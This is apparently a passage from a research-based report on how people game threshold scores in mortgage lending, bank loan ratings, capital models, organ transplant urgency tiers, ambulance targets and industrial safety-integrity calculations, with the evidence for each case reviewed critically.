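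They doubt that resale could have had so large an effect, even on their opponents' figures. In data from one lender, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at a score of 620, from a base above 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points from a base of about 12%. For resale to explain that rise in defaults, a slightly better chance of selling a loan would have to make the lender much more careless.

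Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, maintained that resale weakened checks on low-documentation subprime loans. They added that lenders could sell loans above the cut-off sooner, as well as more often, and so would bear the risk of default for less time. Bubb and Kaufman had found that the difference in selling time was largest for the bigger loans, at about three weeks. Only 0.63% of those loans defaulted in a period of that length, compared with 31.2% overall.

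Bubb and Kaufman make the stronger argument about the jump in defaults at 620. Resale cannot explain a jump among loans that lenders were almost certain to sell on either side of the line. Securitisation may still have made lenders careless in general. If it made them equally careless at 610 and 630, comparing loans around 620 would not reveal the effect.

### Less scrutiny above the line

Both sides accept that lenders looked less closely at applicants with scores of 620 or more. This differs from gaming because nobody needed to change a score. Even if the score ranked applicants perfectly, it could rank the resulting loans in the wrong order, because applicants at 619 had to pass a check that those at 620 skipped. Defaults on these loans therefore reflected the cut-off rule as well as the borrowers, which would have misled anyone who later used them to judge how well the score predicted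 default.

The jump in loan numbers is also a real case of the problem McCrary raised with density tests, in which a gatekeeper's decisions create a step that looks like manipulation. Some borrowers may also have responded to the cut-offs. Among the federally backed loans of 2008 and 2009, Bubb and Kaufman found many more loans at exactly 620 and exactly 660 than at neighbouring scores on either side. They suggest that some people waited to apply until their score reached the cut-off. When the loans at those exact scores are excluded, the step remains at 620 but disappears at 660.

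### Loan officers who tried again

A bank that distrusts its staff's judgement can base lending decisions entirely on a score. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a large European bank that did so. Their data cover 242,011 consumer loan applications handled by 5,634 loan officers between May 2008 and June 2010.

The officer typed in the applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the system rejected the application and the officer could not overrule it. But the officer could change the details and ask for another rating. The bank's ordinary records kept only the last attempt. Most officers did not know that one little-used risk management system stored them all.

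Loan officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on the loans they made and the terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Improving a loan's rating by one notch raised the officer's fee a little, but getting the loan approved was worth about 20 times as much, so nearly all the reward came from getting a loan across the cut-off.

One application from May 2009 shows how a loan officer could change a customer's figures to get past the cut-off. The customer wanted to borrow €4,000, and the officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000. The rating was 12, one notch too poor to pass. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a passing rating of 11. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, which failed, went back to €10,000 and made the loan. The true debts are unknown, but an officer correcting an honest mistake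 would have had no reason to return to €10,000 after replacing it.

On average, officers requested 1.83 ratings per application. In January 2009 the bank became worried about the economy and tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11, without lowering the officers' sales targets. The extra attempts moved with the cut-off:

| | Before January 2009 | From January 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst rating the bank accepted | 14 | 11 |
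| Average attempts when the first rating just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average attempts when the first rating failed by one notch | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Defaults within a year at the worst accepted rating, one or two attempts | 7.09% | 7.83% |
| Defaults within a year at the worst accepted rating, more than two attempts | 12.15% | 10.11% |

After the change, officers made more attempts for applicants whose first score was 12 to 14, which would have passed before but now fell just short. They made fewer attempts for most applicants who first scored 15 or worse, who were now further from passing. This fits the cost-benefit model in the first section, which predicts that officers focus on cases within reach of the threshold.

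At the cut-off, loans with many attempts defaulted much more often than others with the same final rating. At better ratings, the number of attempts made no significant difference to defaults. Berg and colleagues also found that the first rating predicted default, and that the change between the first and last ratings added no useful information. If more attempts had simply meant more careful data entry, the final rating would have been at least as accurate as the first, and loans with many attempts would have performed no worse than others with the same final rating.

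The details of the changes suggest the same thing. Default rates were higher when officers made their attempts in quick succession, which left little time to check anything with the customer. They were also higher when officers lowered the debts or expenses recorded for a customer. Officers needed a document to support added income, but they could lower debts just by leaving some out. The bank inspected a random sample of files, but only after making the loans.

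Experienced officers and those who had recently closed few loans made more attempts. The bank had removed officers' discretion over the decision, but they still controlled the inputs. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, describe the manipulation as widespread, with weaker performers doing more of it towards the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

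### Renting a stranger's credit history

Borrowers cannot edit a FICO score in this way, but in the 2000s some found they could buy a better credit history. An *authorised user* is someone who may spend on another person's credit card without being liable for the bill. Parents often add their children to an account, and spouses add each other. The account then appears on the authorised user's credit file, and if it has a long record of prompt payment, it can raise their score.

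Credit repair firms built a business, known as *piggybacking*, on paying people with good credit records to add strangers to their accounts. According to American Banker's *crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes*, a cardholder typically earned $100 to $200, while a buyer might pay as much as $5,000. This was gaming, because the buyer gained points without becoming any more able to repay. It was also open only to people who could afford the fee.

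In June 2007 Fair Isaac announced that its next formula, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. That would have ended piggybacking, but it would also have removed useful information about the more than 50 million Americans who, by the company's estimate, were legitimate authorised users.

Leaving authorised-user accounts out of the score also raised a legal problem. Federal rules against discrimination in lending require lenders who use credit history to consider accounts shared by spouses. Card companies generally report all authorised users without indicating which are spouses, so a scoring formula cannot use those reports to distinguish a spouse from a stranger who paid to be added to the account (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010). Some lenders told Fair Isaac that they could not lawfully use a score that excluded these accounts, according to American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep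 Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08*.

Fair Isaac, now known as FICO, reversed its decision in 2008, saying it had found a way to count the accounts again while "materially reducing" the effect of tampering. It did not explain the method in its announcement. Secrecy is useful here because publishing a test for suspicious accounts would help credit repair firms avoid detection.

FICO later helped the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, in a case against a credit repair firm. The firm had promised that adding well-kept accounts to a poor credit file would quickly lift a low score into the 700s, but this rarely happened in FICO's simulations. The simulations are evidence that customers overpaid, but weaker evidence that piggybacking was harmless to lenders, because a borrower at 610 needs only ten more points to reach a cut-off of 620.

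### Banks that calculate their own risk

Banks are also scored. Regulators require them to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less of it. International rules that took effect in Germany in 2007 let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's likelihood of default, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

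German banks moved their loans to this system in stages, so *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) could compare loans under the new and old rules. Actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than loans under the old one, yet required less capital.

The financial crisis began soon after the rules changed, and a recession can make even a model built in good faith look too optimistic. But the banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk their models understated, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they told the regulator.

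The capital requirement rises gradually with the estimated risk, so there was no threshold for cases to bunch around, and a density test would have found no bunching. The understatement came to light because someone outside the banks could compare the predictions with which loans eventually defaulted. Loans are well suited to this comparison because they are numerous and most of those that fail do so within a few years.

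### From extra scrutiny to outright refusal

After the financial crisis, many lenders began to treat a credit score of 620 as a minimum, where before it had been a signal to look harder at an application. *The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability* (Laufer and Paciorek, 2016) follows this change in loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which by then dominated lending to people with low scores. Although the FHA repays the lender if a borrower defaults, two of the largest lenders announced in early 2009 that they would require a score of at least 620.

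The government tightened its own rules in 2010, but set the FHA's minimum score at only 500, or 580 for borrowers with a small deposit. The reform mattered more because the government would now review the default rate on each lender's FHA loans, including those bought from other firms, and expel any lender whose rate exceeded a set level. This threshold for lenders led them to impose stricter thresholds on borrowers. Wells Fargo and Bank of America stopped buying FHA loans from other firms if the borrower's score was below 640, though both still made such loans through their own branches. By 2012 few borrowers with scores below 640 were getting a mortgage of any kind.

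A lender that turns away risky applicants does lower its default rate, so this was not gaming. But the applicants became no safer, and some may have become riskier. Laufer and Paciorek found that existing mortgage borrowers fell behind on their debts less often if they could still get a new mortgage, probably because refinancing helped them through difficult periods. For borrowers below the new minimums, the tightening between 2008 and 2011 cut the chance of getting a mortgage in the following quarter by half a percentage point, when the average chance was just under 1%. Across the whole market, the minimums reduced new mortgages by about 2%.

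Fannie Mae had no minimum credit score before 2008 but also adopted one after the crisis. In November 2025 it removed the 620 minimum for loans assessed by its own software, which now relies on a broader analysis of the borrower's finances. Lenders can still set their own minimum, as they did with FHA loans when the official limit was far lower.

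## What happened around clinical urgency scores?

When someone in the United States donates an organ, a computer ranks the compatible patients, mainly by urgency, waiting time and distance. A regional procurement organisation then offers the organ to each patient's hospital in that order. A patient passed over for a heart may die, and the doctor who reports how ill that patient is wants to save them. There are never enough organs, and a doctor who moves one patient up the list moves others down.

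### Treatment as a measure of illness

No laboratory test or physical measurement can accurately rank people waiting for a heart, according to UChicago Medicine's *Hospitals given latitude to select heart transplant candidates*. The rules instead rank patients by how intensively their hospitals are treating them. Someone who needs a machine to circulate their blood is presumably closer to death than someone who can manage at home on tablets.

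That presumption holds only while doctors choose treatments for medical reasons alone. *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority*, an ethics paper from the national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), describes how a doctor can raise a patient's priority by escalating treatment beyond what the patient needs. The patient does receive the treatment and the hospital reports it accurately, but it is no longer a sign of how urgently the patient needs a transplant.

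Doctors rarely leave a catheter in the artery to the lungs for long, because it often causes complications. Its use rose after the heart transplant rules gave priority to patients who had one along with a continuous infusion of heart-strengthening drugs. In some patients, the catheters damaged the blood vessels so badly that doctors could not insert another. According to the OPTN paper, hospitals then cited this damage as a reason to keep these patients in the top category by special exception.

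The heart transplant waiting list had two tiers from 1989. A 1999 reform replaced them with three: 1A, 1B and 2. According to the OPTN paper, 1A, the top tier, was meant for patients expected to live less than a week, but some later waited in it for six to twelve months. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024), a review of the heart rules, reports that the share of transplants going to 1A patients rose from 34% in 1999 to 54% in 2008. By 2014, patients in the tier faced very different risks. While waiting, 4.8% of those with an infected implanted pump died, compared with 35.7% of those on a machine that does the work of both heart and lungs.

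Gaming is only one possible reason for the crowding. Implanted pumps came into wide use in these years, and the rules gave every patient who received one 30 days in tier 1A. From 2002 doctors could choose when to use those days, even for a patient living at home. A 2005 rule change sent hearts farther to reach patients in the top tiers, which would have raised those patients' share of transplants whatever doctors did.

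### Where heart centres compete

If hospitals were gaming the waiting list, those with rivals nearby should have done it more. Scanlon, Hollenbeak and colleagues (2004), in *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?*, found that before the 1999 reform, the more heart centres competed in an area, the more patients they listed in the most severe category. The reform also clarified the criteria for that category, and afterwards the link with competition was no longer statistically significant. Scanlon and colleagues concluded that the new rules had worked.

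A non-significant result does not rule out an effect, as with the density tests that Fitzgerald reran. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, adds that the heart study used aggregate figures. Without clinical data on individual patients, the study could not show whether the gaming changed who received a heart.

William Parker and colleagues (2018) examined data on 12,762 candidates listed for heart transplants at 108 centres between 2010 and 2015. None of these patients met the American Heart Association's criteria for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to keep the organs working. If a centre gave one of them high doses of heart-strengthening drugs or a balloon pump, the researchers counted it as "potential overtreatment". Either treatment could move a patient up the waiting list.

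Overall, 11.6% of candidates were potentially overtreated. Cardiovascular Business' *Some heart transplant centers likely to 'game the waitlist'* reports a rate of 2.1% in the quarter of centres with the lowest rates and 27.6% in the quarter with the highest. Rates at individual centres ranged from 0% to 68%, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Chance explains little of this variation. A centre of average size had about 118 candidates, so if all centres had treated patients alike, most centres of that size would have had rates between about 6% and 17%. Adjusting for differences between patients did not narrow the gap between centres.

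Where a centre had at least two local competitors, the odds of potential overtreatment were 50% higher, although the margin of error ran from 7% to 111%. The link with competition had therefore persisted or returned more than a decade after the 1999 reform. Candidates at the most aggressive centres waited a median of 146 days for a heart, compared with 412 days at the least aggressive, and were more likely to survive. That doesn't mean aggressive treatment saved lives overall, because the hearts they received would otherwise have gone to other people.

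The overtreatment is only "potential" because the American College of Cardiology's *Geographic Variation in Treatment of Heart Transplant Candidates* (2018) lists legitimate reasons to treat a patient intensively without shock, such as very poor physical functioning, organs at risk of damage, or being unable to receive an implanted pump. Parker and colleagues add that a long wait in a low tier may be more dangerous for a patient than the extra treatment, so a doctor thinking only of that patient could overtreat in good conscience. But neither reason explains why the practice would be more common where hospitals compete, unless their patients differ in ways the registry does not record.

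In an accompanying editorial, two cardiologists argued that doctors rarely set out to cheat and that everyone has a "personal fudge factor". The New York teachers who raised marks to 65 were also trying to help individual pupils, but a generous mark took nothing directly from another pupil.

### Balloon pumps after 2018

In October 2018 the United States replaced the three heart transplant tiers with six. Patients on the heart-lung machine went into tier 1. Those on a balloon pump, which sits in the main artery and inflates in time with the heartbeat, went into tier 2. Patients doing well with an implanted pump dropped to tier 4, because the devices had become much safer. The new rules also required measurements for some tiers, to discourage overtreatment. For instance, a hospital had to show cardiogenic shock with a systolic blood pressure below 90 and readings of low blood flow and high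 pressure in the lungs.

Studies that James and Smith review found large changes in how hospitals kept patients alive until a transplant. The figures come from separate studies with slightly different dates:

| Support before transplant | Under the old rules | Under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon pump | 7.0% | 24.9% |
| Heart-lung machine | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Any temporary device | 13.5% | 44.5% |
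| Implanted long-term pump | 41.8% | 21.2% |

Part of this change would have happened even if doctors had not changed how they treated patients. Suppose 300 people are waiting for 100 hearts, and 21 of them (7%) are on balloon pumps. If the rules ignore pumps, about 7 of the 100 recipients will have one. Putting pump patients first gives all 21 a heart and triples their share of recipients to 21%. The designers wanted patients on temporary devices to get hearts sooner, so a rise in device use among recipients is partly what they intended.

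Data on patients as they join the list avoid this problem, because the queue has not yet sorted them. Using such data, a separate study by Parker and colleagues found that hospitals listed more patients with balloon pumps and heart-lung machines after the change, and fewer on drugs alone. Differences in the patients' condition did not fully explain the shift. Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Geographic Variation in Candidate Listing Behavior Under the New Heart Allocation Policy*, likewise found that the use of high-priority tiers exceeded expectations at almost every centre.

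The most suspicious case involves patients whose hearts are abnormally stiff or thick, or malformed from birth. The devices that qualify patients for a high tier generally do little for them, so the new rules placed them in tier 4 and allowed exceptions for their conditions. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that most joined the list in tier 4 but tended to be in tier 2 by the time of transplant. They seem to have reached tier 2 through balloon pumps rather than the exceptions designed for them. Some will have deteriorated while waiting, which would justify a higher tier but would not make the pump a useful treatment.

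Other evidence suggests that doctors did not begin fitting balloon pumps to healthier people. If they had, the average pump patient should have looked healthier after the change, but pump patients had similar characteristics before and after it. Another study found that pump patients who did not get a heart were just as likely to die on the waiting list as before, and more likely to come off it because they had become too ill. James and Smith take this as a sign that doctors were using the pumps on critically ill people.

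Both readings can be partly right, because many patients could reasonably receive either a pump, which puts them in tier 2, or high-dose drugs, which put them in tier 3. Yet in one study of 3,638 tier 2 patients, those on balloon pumps died or deteriorated at about the same rate as tier 3 patients on drugs. When the two treatments are medically close and the pump brings a heart much sooner, a doctor can choose the pump without doing anything improper. The studies are therefore good evidence that the rule changed treatment, but much weaker evidence that the extra pumps went to people who didn't need them.

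The reform achieved much of what it was meant to. The median wait for patients who received a heart fell from 242 days to 78, partly because hospitals accepted hearts from a wider range of donors. Later studies found that survival after transplant was about the same as before.

Hospitals can also request a higher tier than a patient's treatment qualifies for. The 2018 rules sent these requests to reviewers in a different region, so that hospitals would not be judging their neighbours. But the patient moves up as soon as the hospital applies, before the review. A reviewer who disagrees after the transplant cannot give the heart to someone else, and the title of *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) indicates that many patients have their transplant before the review.

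### Intensive care and livers

American liver allocation went through a cleaner change. Until March 2002, a patient in intensive care ranked ahead of everyone outside it, regardless of how sick either was. Within each group the rules sorted patients by a coarse clinical score and then by waiting time. From 1 March 2002, priority depended on a formula called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which predicts a patient's risk of dying without a transplant. It uses three blood tests:

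MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver does not clear, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Being in intensive care no longer counted towards a patient's urgency.

Federal and state authorities alleged that three Chicago hospitals had put patients in intensive care in the 1990s to move them to the top of the liver transplant waiting list. One supposedly critical patient was reportedly out at a restaurant when a liver became available, and another had played a clown at a blood drive. The hospitals denied wrongdoing but paid penalties, including $2 million from the University of Illinois.

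Snyder compared the year before the change with the year after, using records of more than 10,000 transplants. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, while their average MELD score rose from 18.3 to 20.0. If intensive care use had tracked how ill patients were, it should have risen too.

The fall was also much steeper where hospitals competed. Of the 50 donation areas, 23 had only one liver centre, so a patient who was moved up the list there mostly overtook others at the same hospital.

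| | Areas with one centre | Areas with several centres |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients coming from intensive care, before | 13.8% | 26.8% |
| Recipients coming from intensive care, after | 10.4% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD score of those in intensive care, before | 29.4 | 26.0 |
| Average MELD score of those in intensive care, after | 30.7 | 31.3 |

Before the change, competing hospitals had healthier patients in their intensive care units than hospitals with no local rival, but afterwards that difference disappeared. Each additional centre in an area was associated with a further drop of about 3.6 percentage points in intensive care use. This estimate stayed about the same when Snyder allowed for local trends, the scarcity of livers and the prestige of the hospitals. The result for MELD scores inside intensive care was less stable and lost statistical significance in some versions of the analysis.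 Snyder also cautions that the number of centres in an area was not random, so the study doesn't prove that competition caused the gaming.

Snyder found no sign that all this took livers from the sickest patients. If hospitals had been moving healthier people ahead of sicker ones, recipients in competitive areas should have become sicker, relative to those elsewhere, once the trick stopped working, but they didn't. At the upper end of the margin of error, each extra centre would have raised the average MELD score by 0.66 points, which Snyder equates to about 0.3% in expected one-year survival.

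Snyder's explanation is that the hospitals' uses of intensive care cancelled each other out. Suppose hospital A has patients with scores of 30, 24 and 18, and hospital B has patients with scores of 28, 22 and 16. If both put their two sickest patients in intensive care and the list then ranks those four by illness, the order is 30, 28, 24, 22, the same as with nobody in intensive care. If only A does it, A's patient with a score of 24 overtakes B's with 28. Each hospital therefore had to join in to protect its own patients, which led to a lot of unnecessary intensive care and left the queue more or less unchanged.

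This is somewhat reassuring about who received livers. But the comparison is between areas with more and fewer centres, so it would not detect a distortion equally common everywhere. National average scores rose after the change, although they were already rising before it.

### False entries in an objective score

Germany also used MELD to allocate livers, and in 2012 a scandal broke there over doctors who had falsified the information that went into it, even though blood tests are much harder to alter than a decision about where to put a patient. The scandal began at the university hospital in Göttingen and then spread elsewhere.

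One method was to report falsely that a patient was on dialysis, which can raise the score even when all the blood tests are genuine. Dialysis lowers creatinine by cleaning the blood, which would make a patient with failed kidneys look healthier than they are. To correct for this, MELD assigns the maximum creatinine value of 4.0 to anyone who has had dialysis twice in the past week, whatever the test shows. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a normal creatinine of 1.0 scores 15. A false report of dialysis raises that to 28, because the creatinine term in the formula goes from 0 to 9.57 × ln 4, or about 13.

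Doctors can usually defend overtreating a heart patient, but they have no medical excuse for inventing a dialysis session. Inventing one is therefore riskier for the doctor, and it is easier for an inspector to prove because a real session should leave a record. A court in Göttingen nevertheless acquitted the main defendant in 2015, partly because breaking the allocation rules was not then a crime in itself. According to the OPTN paper, organ donation in Germany fell by 20% to 40% after the scandal, so patients whose doctors had reported honestly also lost chances of a transplant.

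False entries left a visible pile-up in the records of English ambulance services. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines a target for ambulances to reach 75% of "category A" calls, the immediately life-threatening ones, within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in March 2002 some services still reached only about 40% of these calls in time. The government then made the target a key part of each service's published star rating, with managers' jobs at risk. Within a year, even the worst service reported reaching nearly 70% in time.

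Response times should tail off smoothly, with slightly fewer responses in the ninth minute than in the eighth. Some services' records showed this pattern, but others had a spike at eight minutes followed by a sudden drop, which suggests that staff had recorded times between eight and nine minutes as eight or less. Inspectors found signs of such "corrections" in a third of services.

Services could also influence the figures by how they sorted calls, because a late ambulance did not count against the target if the call was not in category A. The share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%, far more than differences in local health could plausibly explain. Services also started the clock at different points in a call. A chart of response times would not show any of these differences. At least some of the reported improvement was probably real, because a service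 close to 75% needed to change only a few recorded times to reach it, but the worst services had been far below.

### Skipping the list

An accurate urgency score protects patients only if someone follows the resulting list. Skipping the list to avoid wasting an organ, officially called *allocation out of sequence*, accounted for about 1 in 45 transplanted organs in 2018 and nearly 1 in 5 in 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring*.

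In 2024, a kidney in exceptional condition from a donor in Texas matched Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old who was first on the list and had waited nearly ten years. It went to a man 3,557 places below him. The kidney had been outside the donor's body for ten hours, and a kidney can last up to 48. A New York Times investigation of more than 500,000 transplants reported the case, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted it as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025).

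The organisations skipping patients were also responding to a threshold. In 2020 the government decided to grade them on how many organs they recovered and how many of those were transplanted. From 2026, the lowest performers could lose their contracts. The grades did not depend on whether organs went to the right patient.

The organ procurement organisations responded partly by doing what the government wanted. They put more staff in hospitals to identify donors and recovered organs from older and sicker people, and in 2024 transplants reached a record 41,115. But they also made far more use of "open offers", in which they choose a hospital and let it give the organ to any of its patients. An open offer saves hours of telephone calls and reduces the risk that nobody accepts the organ in time. One organisation, based in St. Louis, required staff to use open offers once a kidney had been outside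 the body for 12 hours, and later cut this to eight hours and then six, although the average kidney is transplanted after 20 hours.

Hospitals also had a reason to favour open offers, because the government and insurers monitor how many of a hospital's patients are alive a year after a transplant, and healthier patients improve that figure. In recent years about 80% of all donated hearts went to patients ill enough to be in hospital, but the share was below 40% when the procurement organisation had skipped the list.

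The organisations argue that hospitals turn down so many organs that following the list to the end would waste them. Some of the increase has causes other than the grades, since the organisations were recovering more organs that were hard to place and new rules meant that many organs had to travel further. Yet 37% of the kidneys that went out of sequence in 2024 were of above-average quality, and the share of organs thrown away rose over the same period. Skipping may still have saved particular organs, but the records are too unreliable for anyone to check. Staff at several organisations said they recorded an open offer only if it succeeded, and others said they always gave "time constraints" as the reason, whether or not it was true.

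The national network committee that reviews these cases should have noticed the problem, but it closed more than 99.5% of them without action. One surgeon who had served on the committee said its members are largely transplant doctors and procurement officials policing themselves.

The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network, ordered closer supervision in February 2025. By June the out-of-sequence share was 15.2%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. In August the government launched a public dashboard that tracks such cases by organisation, according to HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency also began compiling compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations and paused related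 work on continuous priority scores until it had dealt with the problem. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share had fallen to 9% by early 2026.

Official scrutiny does not make organs easier to place, so a drop of more than half within a year suggests that much of the skipping had been avoidable. Judging whether the drop was worthwhile requires knowing how many organs were wasted as a result. The 9% also depends on what procurement organisations enter in the system, and some of their staff had already described leaving offers out.

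## What happened around industrial safety integrity levels?

A company that runs a chemical plant or fuel depot usually calculates its own risk score or hires a consultant to do it. The result determines how reliable the plant's automatic safety systems must be, and more reliable systems cost more. Nobody has measured how often companies game these scores. The evidence comes from regulators who have read the calculations and engineers who have watched others do them.

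### Four grades of reliability

A *safety function* is an automatic action that prevents or limits an accident, such as closing a valve when a tank is nearly full. It is typically carried out by a sensor, a controller and a valve, which sit idle most of the time. The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that the function will not work when the plant needs it. The inverse of the PFD is the *risk reduction factor*. A function that fails once in every 200 demands has a risk reduction factor of 200, which means it makes the accident 200 times rarer.

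The international standard IEC 61508 sorts functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each covering a factor of ten. These are the bands for functions that act only occasionally:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

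Jahanian (2025) explains in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* that a higher SIL typically requires more sophisticated hardware and stricter engineering, operation and maintenance. A plant that needs a risk reduction factor of 90 can install a SIL 1 function, while one that needs 110 has to pay for SIL 2.

### Multiplying the layers

Many companies work out which SIL they need by *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). The analyst takes one possible accident, estimates how often something happens that could start it, and multiplies by the chance that each existing safeguard fails:

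accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

The analyst then divides the result by the frequency the company will tolerate to get the risk reduction a new safety function must provide. Multiplying is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of each other and of the initiating event.

In an invented example, the level in a petrol tank rises too far during filling once in 10 years. An operator is meant to respond to an alarm and stop the flow, but this fails 1 time in 10, so without further protection the tank overflows once in 100 years. The company tolerates 2 accidents in 100,000 years. The further protection must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 500 (0.01 ÷ 0.00002), which falls within SIL 2.

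The analyst may then point out that an overflow kills someone only if the petrol vapour ignites while a person is nearby, and estimate the chance of each at 0.3:

| Included in the calculation | Frequency per year | Required risk reduction | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow only | 0.01 | 500 | SIL 2 |
| Overflow and ignition | 0.003 | 150 | SIL 2 |
| Overflow, ignition and someone nearby | 0.0009 | 45 | SIL 1 |

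The tank is as dangerous as before, but the company can now buy a cheaper shutdown system. Whether this is gaming depends on whether the company's limit of 2 accidents in 100,000 years refers to deaths or to large spills. If it refers to deaths, leaving out the chances that a spill ignites and that someone is nearby would overstate the risk. If it refers to spills, the company probably set the limit knowing that most spills hurt nobody, so including those chances counts them twice.

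### Adding factors after a bad result

Engineers call these extra probabilities *conditional modifiers*. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that some analysts see that a result is too high and then "cook" the numbers by adding modifiers, many of which may not apply to the accident in question. William Bridges and Arthur Dowell, two of the originators of LOPA and the main writers of its first textbook, say with Massello that they frequently see modifiers misused, but they give no count. Looking for modifiers only after a failing result creates the same one-sided error as the New York teachers' re-marking of papers just below 65.

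Bridges and colleagues publish the values their consultancy recommends, which would reverse much of the drop in the invented tank's required risk reduction. If operators respond to an alarm by going to the area, the chance that someone is nearby is 1, which brings that figure back to 150 and the tank back to SIL 2. If the petrol can flow beyond the zone where the site controls ignition sources, the chance of ignition is also 1, and the figure returns to 500.

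They add that estimates of occupancy below 1 have usually proved wrong in real catastrophes, because people are often there dealing with the fault. In one incident at a shift change, operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers from both shifts had gathered to sort out a problem. They also advise avoiding modifiers altogether, although they accept that a company whose limit refers to deaths will overestimate its risk without them.

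A related trick is to count only the time when a process is dangerous. Suppose a reactor runs 200 batches a year, and each batch has a two-hour period in which a loss of cooling would cause a runaway reaction. Those periods make up 4.6% of the year, so an analyst might multiply the frequency of cooling failures by 0.046, cutting the required risk reduction by a factor of 22. But the cooling could fail unnoticed before a dangerous period begins, and the operators would then discover the failure only when the reaction ran away. Bridges and colleagues accept the calculation only if the operators confirm that the cooling works before each dangerous period.

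These adjustments are easy to make because the inputs are so uncertain. Bridges and colleagues say that any single input is usually uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, and a SIL band is also a factor of 10 wide. An analyst can therefore move a result by a whole level just by choosing a different plausible value. Bridges and colleagues also think companies encourage this misuse by setting overly strict limits.

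Bridges and colleagues take their most striking example from nuclear power. They say that American operators seeking a licence had to show that a reactor's core would melt no more than once in a million years, and that hundreds of studies each arrived at that figure. By their count, the world's commercial reactors had eight meltdowns in about 9,000 years of combined operation, or roughly one every thousand years. Results that all equal the limit are an extreme form of bunching, and the accident record suggests they did not reflect real safety. But Bridges and colleagues cite no source for the studies, and they say three of the eight meltdowns were unpublished. Without those three, the rate is still more than 500 times the predicted one. The studies' results could also reflect honest ignorance of how reactors fail rather than gaming.

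### Fifteen studies after Buncefield

In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. The fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, largely because it was early on a Sunday morning, but 43 people had minor injuries and the accident cost around £1 billion. The official investigators recommended that depots install highly reliable systems to prevent overfilling, and that the industry agree on a common way to decide how reliable these systems should be.

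Fuel companies then sent LOPA studies to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Its research laboratory examined 15 of them, seven in detail. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, report that most needed significant improvement. The reviewers accepted the companies' descriptions of their sites without checking them, so they could find poor reasoning and unsupported figures but not false statements about the equipment.

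The most common fault was unsuitable or unsupported data. All 15 studies used generic values from the tables of an industry standard without properly explaining why they fitted the site. One company took its chance of ignition, 0.08, from research on blowouts at offshore platforms, which are very different from a cloud of petrol vapour drifting across a tank farm.

A second fault was breaking one event into several supposedly independent parts. Company D (the review hides the names) considered a ship arriving with more petrol than its papers showed. It multiplied:

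- 4 deliveries a year
- 0.01 for a ship carrying excess fuel
- 0.001 for an outside inspector failing to catch it
- 0.75 for the operator monitoring the transfer
- 0.001 for a second operator watching the gauge at the tank
- 1/9 for the chance that a particular tank was the one affected

The calculated rate was one overfill in 300 million years. Chambers and colleagues objected that the two operators seemed to depend on the same gauge. If a faulty gauge would always mislead both of them, the second operator adds no protection and the rate becomes one in 300,000 years. They also objected to the last step, in which Company D compared the risk for one tank with a limit it had not reduced to apply to a single tank.

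Across the 15 studies, the combined frequency of events that could start an overfill ranged from once in about 4,000 years to 12 times a year. Some of this 50,000-fold difference reflects how many deliveries each site received, and some reflects how analysts classified the same things, since one may count an operator's check as part of the initiating event and another as a separate safeguard. But a regulator could have learned little from the totals about which sites were more dangerous.

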